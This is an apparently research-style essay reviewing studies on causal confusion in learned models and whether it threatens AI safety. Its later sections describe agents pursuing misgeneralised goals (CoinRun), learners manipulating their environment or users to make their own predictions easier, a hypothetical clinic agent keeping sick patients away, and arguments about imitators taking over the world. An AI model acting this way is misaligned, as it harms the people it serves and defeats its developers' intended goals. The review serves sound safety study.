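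Gao and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy and the toxicity of the model's text, but not causal confusion. The model did not get better at predicting text in general, with a perplexity of 13.3 against 13.2 for ordinary pretraining. They trained each model only once. Two follow-up papers support the main result but narrow it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses sped up pretraining, while quality scores and broad labels for topic or format did not. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), fine-grained quality scores did help, but combining them with addresses brought no further gain.

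Training with domain labels can also weaken a model's ability to infer the domain from context. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained transformers on artificial sentences from 32 possible sets of grammar rules. Some models saw full codes for the rules in front of half their training sentences, and others saw no codes. All were then tested on continuing a sentence without codes. Given the first five symbols, the models trained without codes produced a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, and those trained with full codes never did. Given 25 symbols, the models trained without codes scored 82% and those trained with them scored 83%. A model that often receives the label apparently gains less from learning to infer it from a few symbols.

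Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, come closest to testing the premise about compromise answers on real text. They note that a language model asked when the school year starts will answer September, which is wrong in Australia, although the right answer for Australia was probably in its training data too. Their benchmark includes 1,700 such questions, each with different correct answers for two countries. They trained models on news articles, with or without the web address, country and continent in front of each article, and then named the country in the prompt.

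A model with 3 billion parameters shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 21.4% of cases when trained without the labels and 24.1% when trained with them. At 1 billion parameters, the figures were 6.0% and 7.8%. The context stated the domain outright and the models still mostly failed to use it, so putting the information in context does not guarantee that a model will use it. These are small models, and the larger one did much better, so the result is weak evidence about leading systems.

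### From a domain to a cause

A learner that can infer domains might use them to look for causes, as REx does with labelled ones. *ZIN* (2022) does this by splitting the training data into domains across which the current model appears least stable, then training a model to be stable across all of them. It needs information about each example beyond the inputs and outcomes, and the paper derives conditions that this information must meet. For text, the page's address might serve as this information.

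*Do-PFN* (2025) trains a network to predict the effect of an intervention directly from a table of ordinary observations, which it receives as context. The training data come from millions of simulated systems, where the designers can compute what every intervention would do. The ice cream diary fits both a world where shorts matter and one where they don't, so the network's prediction would depend on which systems its designers chose to simulate. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) leaves Do-PFN out of its comparison because Do-PFN's formulation does not ensure that the data determine the effect, which the paper says makes it overestimate uncertainty. High uncertainty is a drawback when the data could settle the question, but it would be the right response to the diary.

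### Separate scores for forecasts and actions

Context considerably weakens the argument that causal confusion sets a lasting limit on forecasts, at least in domains similar to those in the training data. It weakens the argument about actions much less, because knowing the domain doesn't reveal most hidden causes. The experiments on handwriting, bicycles and school years scored only predictions, so they cannot show whether a model that adapts its forecasts also gives better advice.

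A decisive test would need domains where context can improve prediction. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) shows that varying a hidden condition does not guarantee this. In one simulation, a hidden wind pushes an agent across a grid. Averaged evenly over all positions, knowing the wind would reduce the prediction loss by 0.871. At the positions the agent actually reached, the reduction would be only 0.077, partly because the agent had drifted with the wind, so its position already indicated the wind. Moving the agent to a random position every two steps raised the figure to 0.723. Smirnov and colleagues call the remaining gain from knowing the hidden condition predictive headroom and recommend that benchmarks report it. In the two diaries, knowing the place would reduce the average loss from 0.57 to 0.51, so a model has a modest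 amount to gain.

The test could use diaries from a hundred towns, with the weather missing from every diary and some towns kept out of training. For each new town, the model would read some entries and then estimate how often people buy ice cream when they are wearing shorts and when they aren't. It would do this first for the case where nobody interferes, and then for the case where a coin toss decides what people wear. In a town like the sunny place, the correct answers are 89% and 68% without interference, and 83.5% for both groups with the coin toss. A model that had inferred only the climate would answer 89% and 68% in both cases.

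The experimenters should also vary the entries. Some should come from a single day, to check whether the model uses them to infer the weather. Others should include a note that a seller had handed out the shorts, so the clothes are no evidence about the climate and the model's forecast should not move towards the sunny place.

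## Whether confusion shrinks with larger models and more data

A test with diaries from a hundred towns would show whether a model had confused one correlate with one cause. To find out whether confusion in general shrinks as models and data sets grow, researchers need to know how much they can infer from a model's behaviour about what it has learned, which depends mainly on how many different conditions they test.

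### What behaviour can reveal

An agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings, as Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove. They measure success by regret, the gap between the average reward U under the best possible policy and under the agent's own:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

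The changes are interventions on variables in the agent's surroundings, such as fixing a variable at one value, adding a constant to it, or swapping yes and no. They also include mixtures, in which each intervention happens with some probability. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

Suppose the ice cream seller can't see the weather and decides each morning whether to order stock for one customer. An order is profitable if the chance of a sale is above 60%. The customer buys ice cream on 57.5% of days, so the seller shouldn't order. A confused seller, who thinks that wearing shorts raises the chance of a sale from 37% to 83%, makes the same decision, because the customer normally wears shorts on 45% of days and the average is still 57.5%.

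Now suppose someone else decides what the customer wears and chooses shorts on a fraction r of days. A seller who understands the causes still won't order, whatever r is. The confused seller expects a sale with probability 0.37 + 0.46r and starts to order once r passes about one half. Varying r therefore exposes the mistake, and the value at which the confused seller starts to order shows how large it is.

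Correct beliefs can be measured in the same way. Suppose someone prevents the sale on a share q of days and makes the other days sunny. A well-informed seller expects a sale with probability 0.9(1 − q) and stops ordering when q passes one third. An observer who sees the seller stop at that point can calculate the 0.9. The proof extends this idea by using the mixtures at which the best decision changes to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the reward, including variables the agent cannot see.

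The result holds for almost all tasks, with finely tuned exceptions such as a task where a variable changes how much the outcome varies but not its average. If the agent has some regret, the reconstructed probabilities contain errors and weak causal links may be missing. When the regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

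The theorem requires low regret under every mixture of interventions on all the variables in the environment, and no practical test comes close to that. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that succeeds under fewer interventions to have some causal knowledge, but less complete knowledge. Their proof also leaves out decisions that affect the reward by changing the environment, though they expect the result to extend to them. It covers ordering stock, which doesn't change the weather or the customer's habits, but not prescribing a drug, which changes the patient. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that pursue a variety of goals, but it also proves that an optimal agent concerned only with immediate results need not have learned how its actions change the world.

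The theorem describes what a successful agent must have learned, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Any limit on what an agent can learn about causes from its data therefore also limits the changes it can handle.

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Good performance on familiar data is much weaker evidence, because the confused seller and the well-informed one behave alike on such data. A rising score can also mislead. For example, models in CausalGame improved their drones without identifying what was destroying them.

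In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces from our solar system, but it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

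According to Newton, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the model on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used software to fit a formula to its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). When another model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the software recovered Newton's law every time.

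The comparison somewhat favours the other model. A light planet's mass has hardly any effect on its own orbit, so the recorded positions contained little evidence about that mass, which the law includes. But the positions do reveal the distance, which three of the five formulas leave out.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap with the board game Othello. They trained models on 20 million games to predict the next move, and about 90% of the models' top predictions were legal. They then gave each model many small, made-up tasks in which the right answer depended only on the state of the board, and checked whether it gave the same answer for the same board and different answers for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for giving the same answers and 0.62 for giving different ones. A transformer with no previous training scored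 0.71 and 0.84.

The models tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. This is enough to predict a legal next move, but other tasks require finer distinctions. The models therefore predicted accurately without learning the true structure, contrary to what the compression argument would lead one to expect. These experiments test whether a model has learned the structure behind its data, which is a broader question than whether it mistakes a correlate for a cause. They don't show what a much larger model would have learned.

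### Reliance on past actions as models grow

The most direct evidence on model size comes from video games. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) collected more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players in over 40 games, recording the screen, keyboard and mouse 20 times a second. They used behaviour cloning to train transformers with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each size on five amounts of data, from about 6% to 100% of a 7,000-hour subset.

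The models receive the player's past actions as well as the screen, so they can learn to repeat the last action, like the policies de Haan and colleagues trained. Because the models make 20 decisions a second, the last action predicts the next one especially well. Yue and colleagues kept past actions as an input because this made the play more human, with actions that lasted several frames. They saw pronounced causal confusion when they had little data, and also when the model predicted actions without a separate small network to decode them. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model's design.

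They first studied a toy version of the brake indicator. The input says whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake was on a moment ago, and also contains three numbers of random noise. The policy has to decide whether to brake. All the training data come from a driver who brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Because the true cause is known, a simple formula can measure how much the policy relies on it:

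c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

Using natural logarithms, c is about 2.2 for a policy that brakes 90% of the time in the first situation and 10% in the second. It is about 4.6 when those rates are 99% and 1%, and infinite for a perfect policy. A policy that mostly follows the light has a negative c.

Networks with at least one non-linear layer all learned approximately the right rule, and deeper ones learned it faster. A linear network made no progress, although it could have represented the rule exactly. That is surprising, because with the usual logarithmic loss a linear network has no false optimum to get stuck in. The result may depend on the learning rate or the length of training.

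The toy data contain the evidence needed to rule out the light as the cause of braking. Whenever an obstacle appears, the driver brakes while the light is still off, and when one disappears, the light is still on but the driver doesn't brake. The obstacle predicts braking perfectly, so the causal rule has the lowest possible training loss. In the earlier made-up recording with ten stops, by contrast, the light was the better predictor.

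### What the causality score measures

Nobody can list the true causes of every key press in a video game, so Yue and colleagues used a different measure for the large models. They replaced some of the frames in a recording with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the past actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions moved:

score = Σ KL(f(o, a), f(õ, a))

Here f is the model, o the original frames, õ the altered frames and a the past actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The sum runs over many points in many recordings. A model that only continued the past actions would score zero.

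The score generally rose with model size and with the amount of data, except at the smallest amount, 30 million frames. Yue and colleagues conclude that simply scaling up may be a practical remedy for causal confusion in behaviour cloning.

A higher score means that a model depends more on the screen, but not necessarily on the right causes. The brake indicator in the original example was part of the image, so a policy that braked whenever it saw the light would score well, as would a policy that chose its actions by recognising the background. A model can also infer past actions from the screen, because successive frames show how the player has been moving.

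The score also depends on the model's confidence. If altering the frames changes the probability of a key press from 60% to 40%, the divergence is 0.08. If it changes the probability from 90% to 10%, the divergence is 1.76, even though the preferred action reverses in both cases. Growing confidence might be one reason the score kept rising during training even after the models had begun to overfit. At some points in training, a model that had seen only 30 million frames scored higher than the same model trained on 500 million. Yue and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by using each model at the point where its test loss was lowest.

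The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of depth and size. The model with 600 million parameters has 9 layers, while the one with 300 million has 20. The evidence that depth itself helps therefore comes mostly from the toy problem.

Results from actual play partly support the case for scale. In a simple shooting game, the largest model landed 37 more hits than it took, compared with 24 more for the smallest. In a hovercraft race, average lap times showed no clear trend, at 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds from the smallest model to the largest. Judges who didn't know which model they were watching preferred the largest, though they were among the paper's authors.

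More data did not always improve play. Yue and colleagues also pretrained the 600-million-parameter model on unlabelled videos, using another model to guess the players' actions. This set was about ten times as large as the labelled one. The pretraining substantially lowered the test loss, but the judges did not significantly prefer the resulting model. The training and playing software had also resized images with two slightly different functions, which made live play worse, so some of the gap between predicting recordings and playing live was unrelated to causal confusion.

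People also collected a small part of the training data (less than 1%) interactively, by watching a trained policy play and taking over when it got stuck, much as in DAgger. These corrections show what to do in situations that skilled players rarely get into, so they may have mattered more than their share suggests.

Larger models also tend to do better at generating video. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *YoCausal*, ran real videos forwards and backwards through 13 video-generation models and measured how improbable each video was according to each model. Reversing a video of a breaking vase violates both the usual direction of time and the order of cause and effect, while reversing a video of a car on a motorway mainly affects the direction of time. They therefore checked whether the models more often assigned a lower probability to the reversed version when the video showed a clear cause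 and effect.

Larger models tended to rank higher on a combined measure (a rank correlation of 0.66), but people did better than all of them. Newer models also ranked higher, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of size. Xie and colleagues note that they tested intuitive cause and effect, not interventions. A model could do well on their tests by learning which events usually follow which, and still misjudge what would happen if someone intervened.

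### Counterexamples that are too rare

Scale can help a model avoid relying on the brake light because recordings of braking contain moments when the light doesn't match the need to brake. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied what happens when such moments are rare. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent uses a fixed record of situations, actions and rewards to learn which actions earn the most reward, and it collects no data of its own.

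In one task used by Gupta and colleagues, cars queue at a traffic light on a small road, and a tile in the corner turns yellow whenever the car in front of the agent stops. An agent that followed the tile and ignored the traffic light would act correctly at 98% of the recorded moments. The most important exceptions occur when the agent is first in the queue at a red light, with no car in front to trigger the tile. They tested the agents mainly on such exceptions because an ordinary test set would have hidden the fault.

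Agents trained on uniformly sampled data eventually learned to handle the exceptions, but with the tile present they needed four times as many training steps. A calculation with the logarithmic loss shows why longer training can help. Suppose the tile is right in 98% of cases, and a model always gives a probability of 98% to whatever the tile indicates. The model's loss is 0.02 when the tile is right and 3.9 when it is wrong, so the 2% of cases where the tile is wrong account for about four fifths of the average loss. Once a model has learned the common cases, it can reduce its loss further mostly by learning the rare ones, and a larger model has more capacity to do so.

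Gupta and colleagues also tried active sampling, which selects the more informative examples more often. They trained several networks on the same data and measured how much the networks disagreed about the value of each recorded action, compared with the alternatives. If sᵢ is the resulting score for example i, training selects that example with probability

pᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ

Another version uses the size of the network's current error as the score, so nobody has to know in advance which correlation is misleading. If 2% of the examples are exceptions and each has ten times the score of an ordinary example, they make up about 17% of what the network trains on.

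In the traffic task, sampling by disagreement removed most of the delay. In the second task, a maze, the goal was in the top right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and in a random place in 200. Active sampling matched the best performance of uniform sampling in half as many steps, and both ended at about the same level. Performance on the usual goal levelled off after 10,000 to 20,000 steps, but if developers had stopped training then, the agent would still have been confused about where to go.

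The third task was the Atari racing game Enduro, with the previous action displayed on the screen. Agents trained with active sampling earned about 40% more reward than those trained with uniform sampling. Gupta and colleagues had trained agents on 20 Atari games and found this kind of confusion in only a few. In *GABRIL*, however, plain cloning of human play did worse with the previous action on screen in all 15 games tested. This suggests that the effect depends heavily on the training method and on whose play is in the training data.

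They also trained agents on only part of the Enduro data.

| Share of the data | Reward with uniform sampling | Reward with sampling by disagreement about the recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 | 780 |
| 70% | 570 | 850 |
| 90% | 660 | 1,000 |

Training on half the data, well sampled, produced a higher reward than training on nine tenths of it sampled uniformly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve causal confusion if the distribution stays skewed. That is a little too strong, because more data of the same kind did help, though inefficiently. The reward from uniform sampling also rose by 40% between the first row and the last.

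Resampling can only change how often a model trains on existing examples. If the agent had never been first in the queue at a red light, resampling could not have supplied that case. Resampling also fails when the true cause is absent from the input. In the diary of shorts and ice cream, the surprising entries are days when the person wore shorts and bought nothing. Training on those entries more often would lower the model's forecast of ice cream purchases, but the entries would still not record that the sky was grey.

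### Recordings that never separate the clues

A very large robotics data set can still lack the right cases. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings from many laboratories, contains more than a million episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently reached for a can of cola instead. The spoon and cola tasks came from different laboratories' recordings, and Xing and colleagues attribute the mistake to the policies relying on the look of the scene and ignoring the instruction.

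Each laboratory typically records a few tasks from a few camera positions. Within one laboratory's data, the camera position may be unrelated to the task. Once developers pool the data, the camera position reveals the laboratory, and the laboratory reveals which tasks are likely. Xing and colleagues express the strength of this link as a share of the total variety in the data. For two equally large sets with no tasks or camera positions in common, it is

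link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and camera positions within each set, measured in bits. If each laboratory uses one task and one camera position, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the camera position completely determines the task. If each uses four of both, equally often, C is 8 and the link falls to one third. The number of episodes does not appear in the formula, so a laboratory that repeats the same recordings a thousand times leaves the link unchanged.

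The formula slightly overstates how effective variety is. In both cases, the camera position still identifies the laboratory with certainty, and the link falls only because there is more variety to compare it with. The laboratories' data have to overlap to break the link. In a second formula from Xing and colleagues, the link can fall to zero as the overlap becomes complete.

A simulation study trained three kinds of policy on two sets of recordings, each with its own camera positions and object positions, then tested them with camera positions from one set and object positions from the other. The policies generally relied less on shortcuts when there was more variety within each set and less difference between the sets. One of the three, π₀, had already been trained on large robot data sets, but it still relied on shortcuts when the new recordings were confounded.

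Extra variety could also do harm. When the number of camera positions rose from 2 to 10 but each task had its own camera position, one policy's success on new pairings of task and position fell to zero. The more varied data had given it more ways to identify the task without using the instruction.

Xing and colleagues then trained π₀ on a real robot arm, using one instruction filmed from camera position A and a different one filmed from position B. When they gave the second instruction from position A, the robot tended to carry out the first. After they added recordings of a third object, filmed from both positions, the shortcut disappeared and the success rate on unfamiliar pairings of instruction and camera position rose from 20% to 75%.

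The new recordings still didn't show the second instruction from position A. They helped because position A now appeared with two different tasks, so a policy that ignored the instruction could no longer fit the training data. A model may therefore discard a false cause without seeing the exact case it will later be tested on. When Xing and colleagues instead used software to create images of each original scene from the other camera position, the success rate rose to 55%.

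They argue that more recordings with the same fragmented structure could even make policies worse. They did not test this by enlarging Open X-Embodiment or identify which correlations policies trained on it use. In the controlled experiments, however, a few well-chosen recordings corrected an error that earlier training on a large collection had not prevented.

### Generating the missing interventions

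Developers can also generate examples in which they know the effect of every intervention. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write small causal systems as computer programs, adding one variable at a time, up to ten. Running a program with one variable fixed gives the correct answer to a question about an intervention. For a counterfactual question, the software finds which hidden conditions fit what happened, then runs the program again with one thing changed.

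They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on questions about these systems. At each stage, the model answered questions about systems of one size, the software kept the correct answers, and the model trained on those before moving on to larger systems. The variables had meaningless four-letter names, so the model could not rely on facts it had read. Its accuracy on new systems of this kind rose from 14.7% to 39.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 22.5% without this training, and GPT-5.5 scored 44.7%.

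The training carried over to systems with medical variables, where accuracy rose from 18.3% to 31.1%. The smaller model was still far behind GPT-5.5, which scored 60.9% on this familiar subject matter. Accuracy rose with the number of training questions and had not levelled off at the largest number tried. Given the same total of 64,800 questions, a model that progressed from small systems to large ones did better than models trained only on the smallest or only on the largest.

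These examples add information that more pages of the ice cream diary could not. A program in which sunshine causes both shorts-wearing and ice cream sales can also show what happens when someone else chooses the clothes.

But such an answer is true only of the program. If its writer had made wearing shorts a cause of buying ice cream, the program would have given equally consistent answers that were wrong about the real customer. The prompt in these tests also describes the causal system in full, so the results show that a model can get better at working out the consequences of known causes, but not whether it gets better at discovering unknown ones. The model also learned from its own answers after a program had checked them, so the training wasn't purely passive.

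### What the training data contained

The results look less contradictory when sorted by whether the training data could distinguish the cause from the correlate.

| Experiment | Did the data distinguish them? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy braking problem, Yue and colleagues | Yes, whenever an obstacle appeared or disappeared | Non-linear networks learned the cause, and deeper ones learned it faster |
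| Recorded video games, Yue and colleagues | Probably, but nobody measured how often | Larger models and more data generally brought more reliance on the screen |
| Traffic and maze tasks, Gupta and colleagues | Yes, but in only about 2% or 3% of the data | Uniform sampling worked slowly, and active sampling generally worked faster |
| Robot arm with two camera positions, Xing and colleagues | No, until they added a third object | The shortcut disappeared after the addition |
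| Planetary orbits, Vafa and colleagues | Partly, since orbits reveal distances but say little about a planet's mass | Predictions were nearly perfect, but the model did not apply a single law of force |
| Generated causal systems, Astorga and colleagues | Yes, because the prompt stated the causes | Accuracy rose with more questions and a better order |

The orbit example fits this pattern least well. The training data contained every distance, but the model still failed to use distance consistently when it predicted forces. It could predict the next position without representing the force law in a reusable form. Evidence in the data therefore helps only if the training task rewards the model for using it.

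A larger data set usually contains more counterexamples, which may be why larger data sets helped in the video games. But the share of counterexamples need not rise, and none of these studies varied both that share and the size of the model. They therefore don't show how large a model would have to be to avoid confusion if counterexamples made up one case in 10,000 instead of one in 50. If the data contain no counterexamples, a larger model will learn the right cause only if its built-in biases happen to favour it.

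## Whether the remaining confusion is a safety problem

Some causal confusion may survive in large models, because the training data may never separate a cause from its correlate. How dangerous this is depends on which abilities it damages. A model that is bad at everything is unlikely to accomplish much, but one that acts skilfully on a single wrong idea could do a lot of harm.

### Competence and human concepts

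People who argue for a lasting limit distinguish three things developers hope to get from scale: high competence, an understanding of human concepts, and the ability to reason with those concepts. They think causal confusion is most likely to prevent the reasoning, somewhat less likely to prevent the understanding, and least likely to prevent high competence, though they think even that is likely enough to take seriously.

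A model that runs a clinic's appointments can be competent if it predicts who will come and when. It understands health, in the relevant sense, if it can explain that illness makes people visit doctors. It reasons with the concept if it uses that explanation to decide whom the clinic should see. Proponents of the limit count competence and understanding as capabilities, and reasoning with human concepts as part of alignment, which means getting a system to do what people want. They therefore expect confusion to harm alignment more than capability. Their expectation is a judgement, not an experimental result, and a model that can't reason about health will also be worse at some of its work.

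They also give practical reasons for concern. Many powerful abilities may not require causal understanding, so AI companies could keep improving those and leave the confusion in place. If later training suddenly removed the confusion, the model could become much more capable, perhaps before anyone had adjusted the precautions around it.

The forum commenter who used Mendel as an example disagrees and sees confusion as mainly a capability problem. Humans misjudge the effects of their actions too, as they did when they put lead in petrol, and the commenter expects even a superintelligent system to make such mistakes. One could involve something critical to human welfare, such as consciousness, which the system might not experience itself. The commenter doesn't dismiss that risk, but considers it fairly minor compared with the other ways such a system might kill people.

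A defender of the limit partly agreed, saying that a generally intelligent system would, almost by definition, not be causally confused, and argued that scaling up passive training might fail to produce one. But the defender added that models can be more or less confused about how the world works.

Another critic asked for examples of hidden causes that would make a model unsafe and not just less useful, but could think only of harmless ones, such as a text's web address or the memory limit of the computer a program was written for. The critic also found many small, unrelated gaps of this kind less worrying than one hidden cause that affects the whole data set, which could give a model a mistaken picture of the world.

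The clinic is a more troubling example. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep patients healthy, and it concludes that visits cause illness because the people in its records who visit often are in worse health. On a test of 1,000 questions about medicine, staffing and scheduling, with ten about the effects of visits, it could get all ten wrong and still score 99%. It would then use its skill at scheduling to keep sick people away. The more skilful the agent, the more it could reduce visits, perhaps by half where a clumsy agent might manage 5%.

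High average competence therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous mistake. But this agent is also failing at its own goal, and could notice this by checking the patients' health. If it had learned to pursue fewer visits as the goal itself, that check would give it no reason to change course.

### A skilful agent with the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but pursues something other than the goal its developers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin.

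Researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated video game levels, always with a coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

During training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned exactly the same reward. To test what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one it could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore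 learned different substitutes for the coin.

This was online training, since the agent's own moves produced its data. The reward was also correct, unlike the one learned from preferences in the feeding task. Interaction did not expose the mistake because the coin was by the wall in every level the agent could explore, and the agent could not move it. The ice cream seller, by contrast, could separate shorts from sunshine with a random choice each morning.

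Developers can sometimes reduce the confusion by varying the training data. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. Variety was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

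*CoinRun* (2023) tested a different remedy. Its standard agent did only 3.63% better than the baseline, which might just reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent continued to learn in levels with the coin elsewhere, without rewards there, and learned to pursue the coin. Seeing the coin away from its usual location can evidently help, even without rewards to show which of the two matters.

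Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first figure adds up the probability of the path over possible goals R, and the second adds it up over fixed rules d for reacting to the surroundings. In both, η is how plausible the goal or rule was beforehand. If the agent earns little reward but the first figure is higher on average than the second, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

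Langosco and colleagues tried this on simulated paths through a grid. A path that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for large systems.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that a wrong goal is potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one mostly causes accidents. Its CoinRun agent stayed skilled while pursuing the wrong goal, which weakens the claim that a badly confused system would not be very capable. The result is little evidence of how often this happens in systems with far more varied training.

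### Forecasts that affect their own accuracy

A system can also cause harm without pursuing any goal, if people act on its forecasts. For example, if a bank charges more interest when a model predicts a higher risk of default, the higher payments make default more likely. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for such cases.

In a made-up version, an applicant would default with a probability of 5% at the lowest interest rate, and the bank's response to the forecast adds half of the predicted risk:

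default risk = 0.05 + 0.5 × forecast

If the model predicts 8%, the true risk becomes 9%. After retraining on the results, the model predicts 9%, and the risk rises to 9.5%. The forecasts eventually settle at 10%, where they are exactly right. The bank could not tell from the model's accuracy that its own interest rates caused half of the defaults.

Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a medical model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Those patients had done better because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had relied on the prediction and treated them less aggressively, it would have put them in danger. The forecast would then have turned out wrong, which might have alerted someone, whereas the bank's forecast comes true, which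 hides its effect.

The bank's model does not influence which forecast the bank would prefer. Krueger and colleagues studied the further possibility that a learner changes the world in ways that make its own task easier. They call an incentive to do this "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, and is scored on squared error. The best guess for both is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, and so perfectly predictable. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected error in the current round.

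Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the guesses to reduce the error in the current round, almost never led to this trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to guess above 0.5 had easier rounds afterwards, so their copies could spread. Large populations often ended up using the trick, even though the loss function hadn't changed.

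In a second test, the learner played a game in which it either cooperated or defected each round. Defecting earned half a point more in that round, but cooperating earned a whole point more in the next. The developers wanted the learner to consider only the current round, so it should always have defected.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
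| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed this test in three of five runs, even without a population of learners. In those runs it cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeats its last move, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. So cooperation looks better in the learner's experience, although defecting would earn more in any given round.

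This is causal confusion in data that the Q-learner collected itself. A learner can treat observing its own action as equivalent to intervening only if it knows everything that influenced the action, and the Q-learner could not see its previous move. The population failed for a different reason, because a guess above 0.5 really did make the next round easier. Better causal knowledge would correct the Q-learner, but it would not stop developers from selecting systems that do better by changing the world.

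Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who dislike the top article come back less often. In 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the users' interests more and the mix of users faster. At the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. The researchers built the users' responses to articles into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can lead a recommender to exploit such responses, but not how strong they are on real platforms.

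As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefited from any change it made. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation. Training on a fixed data set also hides the incentive, since the learner's outputs can't change the data. Krueger and colleagues call this protection potentially brittle, because developers who don't understand it may remove it by accident. For example, they might retrain a model on data that earlier versions influenced and keep whichever version scores best.

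In passive training, the data never depend on the model's outputs. This makes it hard for the model to learn what its outputs do, but it also means that training can't reward the model for using them to influence the world. Some safety proposals try to keep this safety advantage.

### Imitating people

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025) that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that gained control and then allowed extinction would be easy to distinguish from a human, so it would be a poor imitator, and an advanced system should be a good one.

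In an online discussion, a critic objected that there are no data on what a person would do with sudden, absolute power. Another participant replied that very few people would want to be left with nobody to praise them, and that there would probably be many imitators, none of which would become all-powerful overnight.

Causal confusion casts doubt on the assumption that an advanced imitator will imitate people well. Cloned drivers can match people closely on recordings and still fail to brake, and self-delusion may make a model behave less and less like a person over a long task. These failures weaken the claim about extinction less, because taking over the world would require a long series of effective actions, and the confused policies in these experiments mostly became inept. An inept policy can still kill people if it controls a car or a hospital ward.

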